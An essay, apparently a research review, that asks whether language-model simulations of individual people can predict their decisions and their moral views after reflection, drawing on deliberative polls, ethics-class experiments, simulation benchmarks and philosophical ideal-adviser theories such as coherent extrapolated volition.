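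The students may still have known something about themselves that outsiders didn't. In *The Mixed Blessings of Self-Knowledge in Behavioral Prediction* (2006), Epley and Dunning found that people's predictions about themselves were further off on average than predictions about others, but better at distinguishing who would act from who wouldn't. Simulators show the same split between accuracy and between-person correlation. The split suggests that predictions could easily be improved by using people's own forecasts to rank them and other people's actual behaviour to set the overall level.

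Whether people or those who know them predict better also depends on what is being predicted. Simine Vazire (2010) compared people's ratings of themselves, and their friends' ratings of them, with tests and behaviour in a laboratory. People judged their own anxiety more accurately than their friends did, but their friends were better judges of their intelligence and creativity. Vazire argues that people can feel their own anxiety but have strong reasons to flatter themselves about how clever they are. Knowing someone well doesn't guarantee accuracy, however, since relatives predicting patients' wishes were right 68 percent of the time on average.

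People sometimes fail to predict even simple choices of their own. The University of Miami's *Why people struggle to predict their own future decisions* (2026) describes an experiment by Anujit Chakraborty and Chad Kendall. Participants had a dollar and chose how much to leave invested in an uncertain project, then saw how it was doing and could withdraw the money. Since they could always get out of a bad investment, the size of the worst outcome shouldn't have affected how much they invested. Over 20 or more rounds, it did for about 60 percent of them, even though they almost always withdrew when they should have.

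Chakraborty and Kendall inferred participants' forecasts from their first decision instead of asking for them, so some participants may have known what they would do and failed to use that knowledge. Either way, an observer who had watched the earlier rounds could have predicted the withdrawals almost perfectly. A simulator with a record of someone's choices has the same advantage, even without any insight into that person's character.

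### Errors that self-reports pass on

Most simulators have no such record and rely on what people say about themselves. This limits their accuracy in a way that more self-reports can't fix. In the one-trait model, each answer's error was independent, so the errors averaged out as the number of answers grew. But if the nurse thinks she is more generous than she is, the same error will affect every answer she gives about generosity.

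Suppose people's real generosity has a variance of 1, and the consistent errors in their self-reports have a variance of 0.5 and are unrelated to how generous they are. Even an unlimited number of self-reports can't correlate with real generosity above √(1 ÷ 1.5), or 0.82. If a choice correlates 0.6 with real generosity, self-reports of generosity can correlate with that choice at 0.49 at most. Adding reports from a friend, whose errors are equally large but unrelated to the person's own, raises that limit to 0.54.

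Scoring a simulator against more self-reports hides the problem. The nurse's answer to a new question about her generosity will contain the same error as her earlier answers, so a simulator that has learned her flattering self-image will predict it well. Because its accuracy comes partly from matching that self-image, it will drop when the simulator has to predict her actions. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) makes the related point that language models' training text mostly records what people say rather than what they do.

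Self-descriptions can also be accurate without helping to predict a particular decision. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), an AI interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, asking for concrete stories from their lives. The participants then answered 25 questions about everyday dilemmas with no correct answer, and GPT-5 predicted their answers.

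| What GPT-5 saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| The whole interview | 40.0% |
| The ten main questions and answers | 39.5% |
| A summary of the interview | 38.8% |
| Nothing about the person | 39.2% |
| Most common answer among the other participants, for comparison | 40.7% |

The interviews did not measurably improve the predictions. For 85 percent of the wrong predictions examined, an AI auditor found no evidence in the transcript that would have distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. When a transcript did contain relevant evidence, predicting the option it favoured would have been right less often than predicting the most common answer. Yet the same transcripts helped GPT-5 identify people's Myers-Briggs personality type, raising its success rate from 33 to 54 percent with two guesses per person.

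Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews reveal traits but not how a person decides when her values conflict. Dickinson similarly found that old decisions predicted new ones and traits mostly didn't. But the participants answered the dilemmas only once, so some of the failure may come from answers they wouldn't have repeated. The study also covers only what people say they would do, and if self-reports can't predict that, they are unlikely to do better with real decisions of the same kind.

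### Models against people's own forecasts

The most direct test would have a model and a person forecast the same future choice by that person, then compare both forecasts with the actual choice. No study of this kind seems to have been published. Researchers could also give the model the person's forecast to find out whether combining the two is more accurate than either alone.

The nearest comparison comes from digital health. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025) had language models and human raters predict how people described in short scenarios would behave in programmes meant to change their habits. The models did about as well as the raters, and both differed from real behaviour. The paper suggests the remaining error comes from the difference between imagining an action and doing it. But the raters were predicting the behaviour of strangers, and some said they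 needed to know more about them, so a lack of information could also explain the error.

Asking a simulator what a person would do can also give a different answer from having it act out the situation step by step. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) used a trust game in which a player decides how much money to send to a partner. A model playing a fictional person first forecast how much that person would send, then played the game in the same role. The gap between forecast and play generally widened as the forecast extended further ahead, from one round to six. The study compared the model only with itself, so it doesn't show which method comes closer to how real people behave.

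In any such contest, researchers would have to keep the model's forecast secret from the participants. If the nurse hears a forecast that she will leave her job, and she then leaves, the forecast may have been correct only because she heard it. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) let young adults who were facing a major decision talk to an AI version of themselves 30 years older. The study had 192 participants, including a control group that only imagined the future. Those who met a future self who had taken one of the two options shifted significantly towards that option.

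## How moral views change after reflection, and whether models predict it

Nobody has completed an ideal process of moral reflection, so the closest evidence comes from studies that measure people's views or behaviour before and after a few hours or days of learning and argument.

### A weekend of argument

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polls to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had time and good information. Organisers survey a random sample, send the participants balanced briefing materials and bring them together for a few days. Participants discuss the issues in small moderated groups, question experts who disagree, and then answer the same survey again in private. In *Considered Opinions*, Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell describe the first deliberative poll, in which 301 people met in Manchester in 1994 to discuss crime.

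The best-known American example is America in One Room, which Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) report in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* In September 2019, 526 registered voters met in Dallas for four days, while a control group of 844 only answered the surveys. Both groups rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The table shows average ratings before and after for some of the 26 proposals that most divided the parties.

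| Proposal | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Resettle fewer refugees | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.30 → 2.39 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 4.24 → 6.15 | 7.16 → 8.56 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 3.26 → 2.57 | 8.31 → 6.34 |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 2.68 → 1.35 | 6.82 → 3.51 |

The control group's answers barely changed. Compared with that group, the two parties moved significantly closer together, or onto the same side, on 20 of the 26 proposals.

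Discussion seems to matter more than reading. Fishkin and colleagues note that in earlier polls, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomized trials, describes a poll on an airport and revenue sharing in which groups discussed the two topics in different orders. Halfway through, views on revenue sharing had changed dramatically in the groups that had discussed it, but not in the groups that hadn't discussed it yet.

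### Average shifts and individual changes

Han, Fishkin and Luskin's *Deliberation and Net Attitude Change* distinguishes net change, the shift in the average, from gross change, which counts every individual's movement in either direction. A simulator of one person has to predict how that person's view changes, but most published results report only the net change.

The net change in a group's support sets a minimum for how many of its members changed their minds. Republican support for resettling fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 percent, so at least 31 in 100 Republicans stopped supporting it, and more did if others started to. By the same reasoning, at least 41 in 100 Democrats stopped supporting the newborn bonds.

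Many people can also change their answers while overall support barely changes. In 2017, a South Korean panel considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports that among people who chose a side, support for resuming was 57.0 percent at the start and 59.2 percent at the end. But the undecided share of the panel fell from 35.8 to 3.3 percent, so at least about a third of the members changed their answer.

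It is unclear why some people change their views after deliberation and others don't. Sanders (2012), in *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, compared 348 Europeans who deliberated for three days with a control group of 729. The deliberators became more liberal on immigration, greener and more pro-European. Sanders tested five explanations: the kind of people who attended, their gains in knowledge, the quality of discussion, pressure to conform, and the influence of the experts and politicians. None explained the changes satisfactorily, and different factors seemed to affect different people. A simulator therefore can't rely on a simple rule like "people who learn more change more".

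The effect of deliberation also depends on the subject. According to Smets and Isernia, who studied the same event, participants' beliefs changed on technical issues such as climate change, but deliberation strengthened existing beliefs on emotive issues such as immigration. The average can still move if one side's beliefs strengthen more than the other's. *DeliberationBench* (2026) similarly reports that deliberation can bring opposing sides closer on complex policy questions, rather than symbolic ones tied to identity. Moral disagreements such as those about abortion seem closer to the symbolic kind, so these polls may overstate how much moral views would change.

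### A class that changed what students bought

Ethics classes give more direct evidence on a moral question. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 university students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read a philosophy article, could watch a short video, and had a 50-minute discussion. The researchers then examined the students' meal-card purchases without having told them beforehand.

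In the group that studied meat ethics, meat fell from 52 to 45 percent of meal-plan spending. *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior*, a report by the philosophy news site Daily Nous, adds that this share showed no sign of rising again during the two months of data. The three researchers ran a similar study with 730 students in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023) and again found an effect.

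This is impressive for so little teaching, and purchases are better evidence than what students say about their diets. But the average could mean that every student cut spending on meat by about a seventh, or that about one meat eater in seven gave up meat.

Schwitzgebel told Scientific American that the team chose the topic of eating meat partly because students' attitudes to it are variable and unstable. More settled moral views would probably change less.

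The follow-up study used James Rachels' "Basic Argument for Vegetarianism", and half the students also saw a video promoting vegetarianism with factory-farm footage. A view reached after reflection should also hold up against the best objections to the argument, so a change after hearing mostly one side is weaker evidence of what a student would conclude after hearing both.

### Whether reflection settles on one answer

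A person who hears every argument may still reach a conclusion that depends on which came first. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested this on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 other academics. Participants judged two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar. In the Switch case, someone diverts the boxcar onto a track where it kills one person. In the other case, someone stops it by pushing a person in front of it (Push) or dropping one through a trapdoor (Drop).

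| Share who rated the two cases as morally equal | Switch came first | Switch came second |
|---|---|---|
| All participants, Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| All participants, Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specialising in ethics, either pair | 26% | 56% |

The order affected philosophers about as much as other academics. It also affected those who claimed expertise on these problems and those who said they had a stable opinion. The figures for the ethics specialists imply that at least 30% would have given a different verdict in the other order, although with 99 people the margin of error is about 18 percentage points.

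Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the case. They took about twice as long as the rest, with a median of 98 seconds on the first case, but the extra time didn't reduce the effect of order. A minute or two is very little time to reflect. The result for specialists is more worrying because they have had years to think about such cases.

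Question order had less effect on agreement with general principles. When Switch came first, 59 percent of philosophers agreed that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect, compared with 62 percent when it came second. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman had found a 16-point difference on the same principle in an earlier study, so it is unclear how stable views on such principles are.

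If effects like these persist through longer reflection, the nurse's conclusion about assisted dying will depend on the order in which she meets the arguments. A simulator could then predict her view after a particular course of reading, or the range of views she might reach across many such courses, but a single prediction that doesn't specify the reading would be misleading.

### Hours and days instead of years

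Philosophers disagree about what ideal reflection involves, but most accounts of it require far more than these studies provide. America in One Room covered five subjects in 90-minute sessions. If each subject had one small-group session and one session with experts, participants had about 20 minutes per proposal.

Fishkin and colleagues say that later surveys found some of the changes had faded, but others, such as those in voting intentions, were still large more than a year later. PolicyEd (2022), an educational website, however, says that participants ultimately returned to their old views.

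This makes it unclear whether a simulator should try to predict someone's answer on the last day of the weekend or her answer in the later survey. If she returned to her old view because she forgot the arguments, her last-day answer is probably closer to her reflective conclusion. If she had changed her mind only because of the weekend's friendly atmosphere, the later answer is closer. Surveys at both times can show that she moved back, but not why.

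### Predicting one person's updates

Few studies have tested whether models can predict how an individual's views change. For *HugAgent*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) interviewed people about health care, surveillance cameras and zoning, and kept 54 participants after quality checks. They also asked participants how their opinions would change under new conditions, such as if camera footage were kept for only two days. Models had to predict the new ratings of the policy and of the reasons behind it. A prediction counted as correct if it was within one point on a 5-point scale or two points on a 10-point scale.

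| What GPT-4o saw | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Demographics only | 39.8% |
| Another person's interview on the same topic | 39.3% |
| The person's own interview on a different topic | 44.6% |
| The person's own interview and survey answers on the same topic | 63.1% |
| People's own answers two weeks apart, for comparison | 85.7% |

Information from the same topic closes 51 percent of the gap between demographics and the retest, while the interview on a different topic closes only 10 percent. This is a large loss of person-specific signal, but the retest covers only 13 people. Some of the same-topic gain may also come from knowing a person's initial view rather than how she changes her mind.

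Most of the models tested scored between 58 and 69 percent, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 the highest. Always giving the most common answer scored 58 percent, so several models barely beat this baseline on this measure, though their average errors were much smaller. Showing the model more than the first five interview questions and answers hardly helped, as accuracy stayed within one point of its starting level.

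The models were much better at predicting the direction of a change than whether one would occur. On health care, GPT-4o scored 89 percent on direction but only 49 percent on whether the person changed, compared with 97 and 80 percent for people retested. GPT-4o tended to predict no change, whereas the models in Pohl and colleagues' experiment with Reddit comments predicted change too often. Models may therefore be poor at predicting who will change without having a general bias that could be corrected.

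These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. A larger limitation is that the participants were answering a changed question rather than reflecting longer on the same one. Someone who accepts cameras once the footage is deleted after two days is judging a different policy, possibly by the same values.

### Simulating a deliberative poll

Jang and colleagues tried to reproduce the South Korean panel's deliberation. For each of six models, they built 498 simulated participants from real people's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The simulated participants answered the survey, read short summaries of both sides, and debated for three rounds in groups of six. The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming construction among those who chose a side.

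| | Before | After the information | After the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 |

All six simulations ended with a majority for halting construction, while the real panel favoured resuming it. Predicting no change from the panel's initial 57.0 percent gives an error of 2.2 points, compared with 10 to 29 points for the models. That comparison is a little unfair, because the simulations lacked the panel's real starting answers. When Jang and colleagues supplied those answers, the errors were still 5 to 16 points.

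The models had not simply lacked knowledge of the outcome. When asked directly, all six correctly said that the panel had recommended resuming construction.

Discussion had little effect on the simulated participants' final views, although real deliberative polls depend on people listening to each other. When the simulated participants saw only their own earlier statements, the final percentages differed from those after a debate by at most 9 points. In a separate test, GPT-6 Sol's participants switched sides 75 percent of the time after an argument with no named source, 18 percent of the time when the same argument came from a fellow participant, and 93 percent of the time when it appeared to be their own previous statement.

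Five facts per person is very little data, and three rounds of short statements are a poor substitute for a three-day meeting with experts. The study also can't show whether the simulated people who changed their views matched the real panel members who did, because the organisers never released the members' later answers.

### A test of who changes

A better test would use a deliberative poll that recorded each person's answers before and after deliberation. Researchers would give the simulator everything recorded about a person beforehand, along with the briefing materials, and have it predict her final answers. They would then compare its errors with those of several simpler predictions.

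| Simple prediction | What it requires | What beating it would show |
|---|---|---|
| No change | The person's first answer | The simulator anticipates some of the movement |
| First answer plus the group's average shift | Other participants' answers before and after | It predicts who moves more or less than average |
| A regression on first answer and party | The same, plus everyone's party | It uses information specific to the person |

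The Republicans who began at 10 on resettling fewer refugees show why the second and third rows matter. Their average afterwards was 6.49, so predicting no change would miss by 3.51 points on average. Predicting 6.49 for each of them removes the average error, but the accuracy of that prediction depends on how each person's rating changed. If all of them moved to about 6.5, there would be almost nothing left to predict. If 35 percent moved to 0 and the rest stayed at 10, the typical error would still be 4.8 points, and a simulator that could identify the 35 percent would be far more accurate.

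Some extreme answers are out of character, so a simulator could score well just by predicting that extreme answers will move back towards the middle. The regression guards against this, as does running the same test on the control group. If a simulator predicts changes equally well among people who never deliberated, it hasn't shown that it can predict the effects of deliberation.

A poll the size of America in One Room would be large enough to test whether models predict how individuals' views change. With 500 people, the correlation between predicted and actual changes has a standard error of about 0.045, compared with 0.14 for the 54 people in HugAgent. But America in One Room's average shifts by party are already public, so a model may have learned them in training. A new poll would be a cleaner test.

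An online deliberation called Shaping Our Future may also have produced suitable data. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links the transcript of each discussion room to the participants' surveys from before and after, and uses them to study shifts in whole groups. Researchers could use such transcripts to test whether a simulator can predict a person's final view when given the arguments that person heard, and test separately whether it can do so without them.

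The version without transcripts is closer to the intended use. It should also withhold the other participants' later answers, because in that use no one has done the year of reflection yet, so there is no average shift to calculate. The only simple prediction is then that the person's view stays the same, and a simulator has to be more accurate than that using only their earlier data and the model's general knowledge.

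## Whether falling fidelity undermines simulated moral reflection

Several philosophers hold that what is good for someone, or what she has reason to do, depends on what an ideal version of her would want. If they are right, a person could learn something important about her own life from a good enough simulation of her reflection. But no one has ever observed the ideal version, and simulations capture less of what is specific to a person as questions move further from the data.

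### What an ideal version of a person would want

The simplest theory is that getting what you want is good for you. Part of its appeal, according to Noggle (1999) in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, is that it explains why a person's good matters to that person. The theory fails when people are mistaken. In an article on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to drink from a glass she thinks contains water, when it contains bleach.

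Something can be good for her even if she wouldn't want it with full information. For example, someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her wouldn't want to, because she would already know.

In 1986, the philosopher Peter Railton proposed treating the ideal version of a person as an adviser. In a passage quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), he imagines an ordinary person, A, and an idealized version, A+, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full information about A's mind and circumstances. On this account, what is good for A is what A+ would want A to want in A's actual position. For example, A+ knows when the film starts but would still want A, who doesn't, to look it up.

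David Lewis (1989) defended a similar theory, in which something is a value if we would want to want it after imagining it as fully as possible. Michael Smith (1994) applied the idea to reasons for action. On his account, the nurse has reason to do what a fully rational version of her would want her to do in her actual circumstances.

Tubert, in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, argues that this kind of advice depends so heavily on the actual person's psychology that it can only provide reasons connected to her own motivation. If so, a wise adviser who knows nothing about the nurse can't give her such advice, and neither can a simulator that loses the information specific to her.

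These theories also concern different questions. Railton's account is about what is good for a person, and *Facts and Values* (Railton, 2003) also deals with non-moral goodness, such as which lives are good to lead. Whether assisted dying should be legal is a moral question, and the nurse's ideal adviser might tell her that campaigning to legalize it would be right but bad for her. A prompt for her "ideal view" leaves unclear whether it means her view of what is right or of what is good for her.

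### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI work out something like an ideal adviser's answer. It would do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", but only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed.

Yudkowsky explains the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks it is inside. It is actually in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is to have box B. Three quantities describe how hard a volition is to work out:

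- Spread is how unpredictable it is.
- Muddle is how far it contradicts itself.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain to the person today. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree. At a medium one, he would need long education and argument, and at a long one, he would find the result incomprehensible.

In a comment on the article by crazy88 and a co-author, Yudkowsky describes how an AI might do this for one person. The AI first builds a model that accurately predicts her decisions, including the decision to drink the bleach. It then separates her values from her beliefs, replaces the false beliefs with true ones and runs the model again. It could also give the model more time to think and more knowledge of itself. Yudkowsky expects the first model to be very messy and says that getting coherent advice from it isn't simple.

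Researchers have so far tested only the first stage. A simulator that exactly matched the nurse's present answers would repeat all her mistakes, and researchers can't use those answers to check the changes that the second stage makes. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that the proposal requires solving the whole extrapolation problem. It proposes starting instead from requirements such as accuracy and competence, which people can already check against the outside world.

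However, crazy88 and their co-author point out that a method for finding out what is good for someone can be useful even if it sometimes fails, unlike a philosophical definition of what is good for someone, which has to be right in every case.

Some recent proposals use language models. Jan Leike's *Building towards Coherent Extrapolated Volition with language models* (2023) starts with questions that chatbots already face, such as whether to refuse to tell a racist joke, and moves on to questions they may face later, such as which scientific research to pursue. A commenter called the proposal in *Alignment do what I would have wanted you to do* a single-person version of Yudkowsky's idea.

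Others try to build a more accurate copy of the person. Turchin and Sitelew (2024), in *Sideloading*, describe a person in a book-length prompt and repeatedly refine it with that person's feedback. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* argues that a close enough emulation of a person would largely share that person's values. Better copies could make the first stage much more accurate, but even a perfect copy of the nurse as she is today would still have to do the reflecting, and somebody would have to decide what it reads and for how long.

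### The argument from decay

The evidence on fidelity suggests a general argument against all of these proposals:

1. The person-specific signal shrinks as questions move away from the conditioning data.
2. Reflective conclusions are far from that data, because the topic, the time and the state of the person can all be new.
3. Where the signal runs out, the model prior fills the gap.
4. So a simulated reflective conclusion reflects the model more than the person.

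The first premise is true on average, but only if "away from" means "less related to". A person's record can still help predict their answers to new questions. In Peng and colleagues' new experiments, for example, a full record greatly improved predictions of who felt a lack of control. If the nurse's interview covers her religion and her years of caring for dying patients, her view of assisted dying may be easier to predict than her choice of printer.

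The distance between a person's present views and her reflective conclusions depends on what reflection has to change. If the nurse opposes a drug only because she has read a false report about its side effects, correcting that belief is a short step, like telling Fred about the box. A year of reading moral philosophy is a much longer one. Researchers can reduce the distance in topic by asking her about assisted dying now, and many attitudes are stable enough that a gap of a few years may not matter much. But however much they learn about her present views, the simulation must still predict what she would think after a year of reading she has not done.

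The third premise has good support for ordinary questions, since the simulated answers in the same experiments stayed closer to the model's default answers than to the real person's. A comment on *Alignment do what I would have wanted you to do* suggests why reflection could be worse. Nobody knows how to build a working fusion power plant, so the blueprints on today's internet are fictional or wrong, and a model that predicts text will produce more like them. Nobody has written down the nurse's reflective conclusion either, so the model may imitate how wise people sound in books. Models trained to reason may do better than the pure text predictors the comment describes, but they also have no examples of finished reflection to learn from.

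The model prior is often a decent guess at what people in general think on a survey question. But nobody knows what people in general would conclude after ideal reflection, so nobody can tell whether the prior is a good guess at those conclusions. The prior also depends on the model. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) cites research by Sachdeva and van Nuenen that found low agreement between models on everyday moral dilemmas.

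Whether the argument's conclusion holds for a particular simulation is partly testable, even without any human answers. Researchers could simulate several people's reflection with several models, then see what changes the result more. Here are made-up conclusions about assisted dying, from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly in favour):

| | Nurse | Teacher | Farmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 | 6 | 5 |
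| Model B | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Changing the person moves the answer by at most one point, while changing the model moves it by three. Anyone who ran only Model A might conclude that reflection leads everyone to support assisted dying. Model B gives different answers, so either this conclusion is false or at least one of the models is inaccurate.

### Twenty steps of reasoning

Reflection also takes many steps, and the simulation can go wrong at any of them. Suppose the simulated nurse considers 20 arguments in turn, and each time the simulator has a probability *p* of responding as she would. If the errors are independent, the probability that all 20 responses match hers is *p*²⁰, which is 0.82 when *p* is 0.99 and 0.36 when *p* is 0.95. Even a simulator that is 95% accurate at each step would therefore usually respond differently from her at least once.

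But the errors probably aren't independent, which could make the whole chain more or less accurate. For example, the simulator might misread the nurse at the start in 5 percent of runs and get every step wrong, but get every step right in all other runs. Each step would then be faithful 95 percent of the time, and so would the whole chain.

In the opposite case, the simulator always wrongly predicts what she does when respect for a patient's wishes conflicts with protecting life, and gets everything else right. If this conflict comes up exactly once in every chain, and is equally likely at any of the 20 steps, each step is again faithful 95 percent of the time, but no chain is faithful from start to finish. So when steps are faithful 95 percent of the time on average, the share of chains that are faithful throughout can be anywhere from 0 to 95 percent.

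Each step takes the simulated nurse further from the person in the data, so fidelity may also fall from step to step, which the average would not show. If the first step has a 5 percent chance of going wrong, and that chance rises by half a percentage point with each step, all 20 steps are faithful only 13 percent of the time.

However, a wrong step doesn't always lead to a wrong conclusion, because people come back to arguments they misjudged. Suppose that at each step a faithful simulation has a 5 percent chance of diverging from what the nurse would think, and one that has diverged has a 50 percent chance of returning. After 20 steps, it matches the nurse's thinking about 91 percent of the time. So whether simulated reflection corrects its errors this way matters more than the number of steps. It won't correct an error that comes from the model's own moral outlook, because rereading the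 argument with the same outlook gives the same result.

### If everyone would reach the same view

One reply to the argument from decay is that individual detail matters less after reflection. People disagree partly because they have different information, have made different mistakes and have had too little time to think. If reflection removes these causes of disagreement, the nurse's conclusion will be much like everyone else's, and a simulator that captures nothing specific to the nurse can still predict it. Smith expected fully rational people to agree about what there is reason to do.

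The reply is probably right about some questions. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* suggests, for example, that nearly all humans, fully extrapolated, might want not to be turned into paperclips. A simulator doesn't need an interview with the nurse to predict that the nurse would share this preference.

This argument is much less convincing for the questions people would want help with. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) casts doubt on the idea that humanity's many moral disagreements all result from misunderstanding, too little time to think or impulses that our best selves would reject. The evidence from real deliberation is mixed. Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on many policies at America in One Room, but philosophers who specialise in ethics still disagree after decades of thought.

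Convergence in people's reflective views wouldn't make the simulation accurate either. If those views had a standard deviation of only 0.3 on a seven-point scale, ignoring individual differences would add very little error. But a model whose view was a point away from where people converge would still be wrong by about a point for nearly everyone. The model would have to reach the same view as people do, and we can't check that on questions where people haven't converged yet.

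### If the reasons are good enough

Perhaps it doesn't matter whose conclusion it is, because a good moral argument, like a proof, might be valid no matter who finds it. Suppose the simulated nurse changes her mind about assisted dying because she notices that her objection rests on a false belief about how often patients regret asking for it. The real nurse can look up the figures, see that the objection fails and change her mind too, so she learns something even if the simulator is a poor likeness of her.

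This is a strong defence of using models to find arguments. But it doesn't support the claim that the simulation shows what she *would* conclude, since the argument would be just as good if it came from a book. The defence also works best when the argument exposes a factual mistake or a contradiction. Many moral conclusions depend instead on how much weight someone gives to considerations she already accepts. The nurse may agree that legal assisted dying would spare some patients terrible suffering and put pressure on others to die. These reasons alone don't determine which matters more to her, and a capable model could write a persuasive essay for either side.

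### If only her broad values have to be right

A more modest hope is that the simulator needs only a person's general values and can work out the rest. This is plausible because a fairly small number of answers can show where someone falls on a broad trait, and language models contain far more factual knowledge than the person has. In Yudkowsky's two-stage method, the model would add true beliefs to the person's values.

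Simulated reflection should work when the nurse's values clearly favour one side. Suppose she would support legalisation only if the weight she gives to patients' wishes, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above 0.5. A simulator estimates that weight with normally distributed errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.1. If her real weight is 0.7, the estimate falls on the correct side of 0.5 about 98 percent of the time. This drops to 84 percent at 0.6 and 58 percent at 0.52. The simulator is therefore least reliable in close cases, which are probably the ones she would most want to reflect on.

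This kind of weight may also be hard to get from an interview, since Su and colleagues' interviews didn't help GPT-5 predict choices in dilemmas where values conflict.

Reflection may also change the values themselves. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become chief, with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a certain kind of mathematical pattern can die out. Correcting a few of the hunter-gatherer's beliefs wouldn't turn the first set of desires into the second. Learning had to create new interests, and you couldn't tell which ones from a list of broad values at the start.

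### If the person checks every step

The nurse could also read the argument and the simulated response at each step, then accept or correct the response. Errors would no longer build up unnoticed, and each step would stay within what Yudkowsky calls a short distance. This also fits his suggestion that people who want to help a friend should not extrapolate the friend's wishes further than the friend would readily agree to.

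I think this reply is the best of the four, though it changes the method a good deal.

The more steps the nurse reviews, the more of the reflecting she does herself, and she can't check a year of simulated reflection in an afternoon. If she reviewed a random 20 of 400 steps and accepted them all, up to about 14 percent of the steps could still be wrong (at 95 percent confidence). Some researchers therefore have the model help the person think instead of simulating them. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), for example, uses a language model to guide people through a dialogue about their values.

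Her approval is also weaker evidence if the model has influenced it. In *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026), 20 people compared their ratings of their own values with ratings an AI had inferred from their conversations. Thirteen left convinced that AI can understand human values, and the paper concludes that the AI's version changed how participants saw themselves. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports, as its title indicates, that LLMs can change people's morality, and examines whether such influence can last for weeks and affect real decisions. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), which proposes "AI reflectors" to draw out people's considered preferences, leaves open how to prompt reflection without pushing people towards a particular view.

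### Whether there is one conclusion to predict

The argument from decay depends on the nurse having a reflective conclusion that the simulator could fail to predict. Long before language models existed, philosophers doubted that people have such conclusions. Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that it is unworkable to define a person's well-being by what she would want with full information.

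As crazy88 and the co-author explain it, one of Sobel's objections is that a person's outlook changes over time, so she has many possible ideal advisers, and they may disagree. Another is that perhaps you can judge some lives only by living them, but living one can leave you unable to experience another without bias. The adviser could live each life, forget it, and get all the memories back at the end, but remembering a life from a new point of view may be nothing like living it.

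crazy88 and the co-author suggest a parliament as a practical answer. A computer would simulate many versions of the person, starting at different times and developing in different ways, and let them vote and trade. This does turn many voices into one result, although the result depends on who gets a seat and how the voting works.

Connie Rosati's objections (1995) bear more directly on simulators. According to a review by Norlin (1995), Rosati first argues that a person may not care what her adviser wants. The adviser needs empathy to understand how tactless remarks hurt the person's friends, but if she has no empathy herself, the adviser's wishes may mean nothing to her. Rosati's second objection is that an adviser able to fully appreciate both a sympathetic life and an insensitive one would have no personality of its own on which to base a preference.

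Norlin replies that Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. The objections also apply only to an adviser who knows everything, not to one who knows as much as the person herself could know. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (Beaulieu 1997) defends the full-information account by counting a person's ideals about who to be as part of her motivation. Both replies keep the adviser closer to the real person, so a simulation of the adviser would also have to depart less from that person.

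David Velleman pointed out in 1988 that the same facts can move people differently depending on whether they are presented in words, pictures or figures. The nurse might react differently to a table of survival times than to a film about one patient, and "full information" doesn't specify which she should see.

*Against utilitarianism* quotes a 2005 passage in which David Enoch explains why it is difficult to choose the best procedure for reflection. We check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, if the nurse's ideal view makes something good for her instead of detecting that it is good, we have no independent answer to test different kinds of reflection against. Asking which kind she would choose after reflection doesn't help, because we first have to decide how she reflects.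 Yudkowsky recognises that different starting procedures might lead to different stable endpoints, or might all lead to much the same one.

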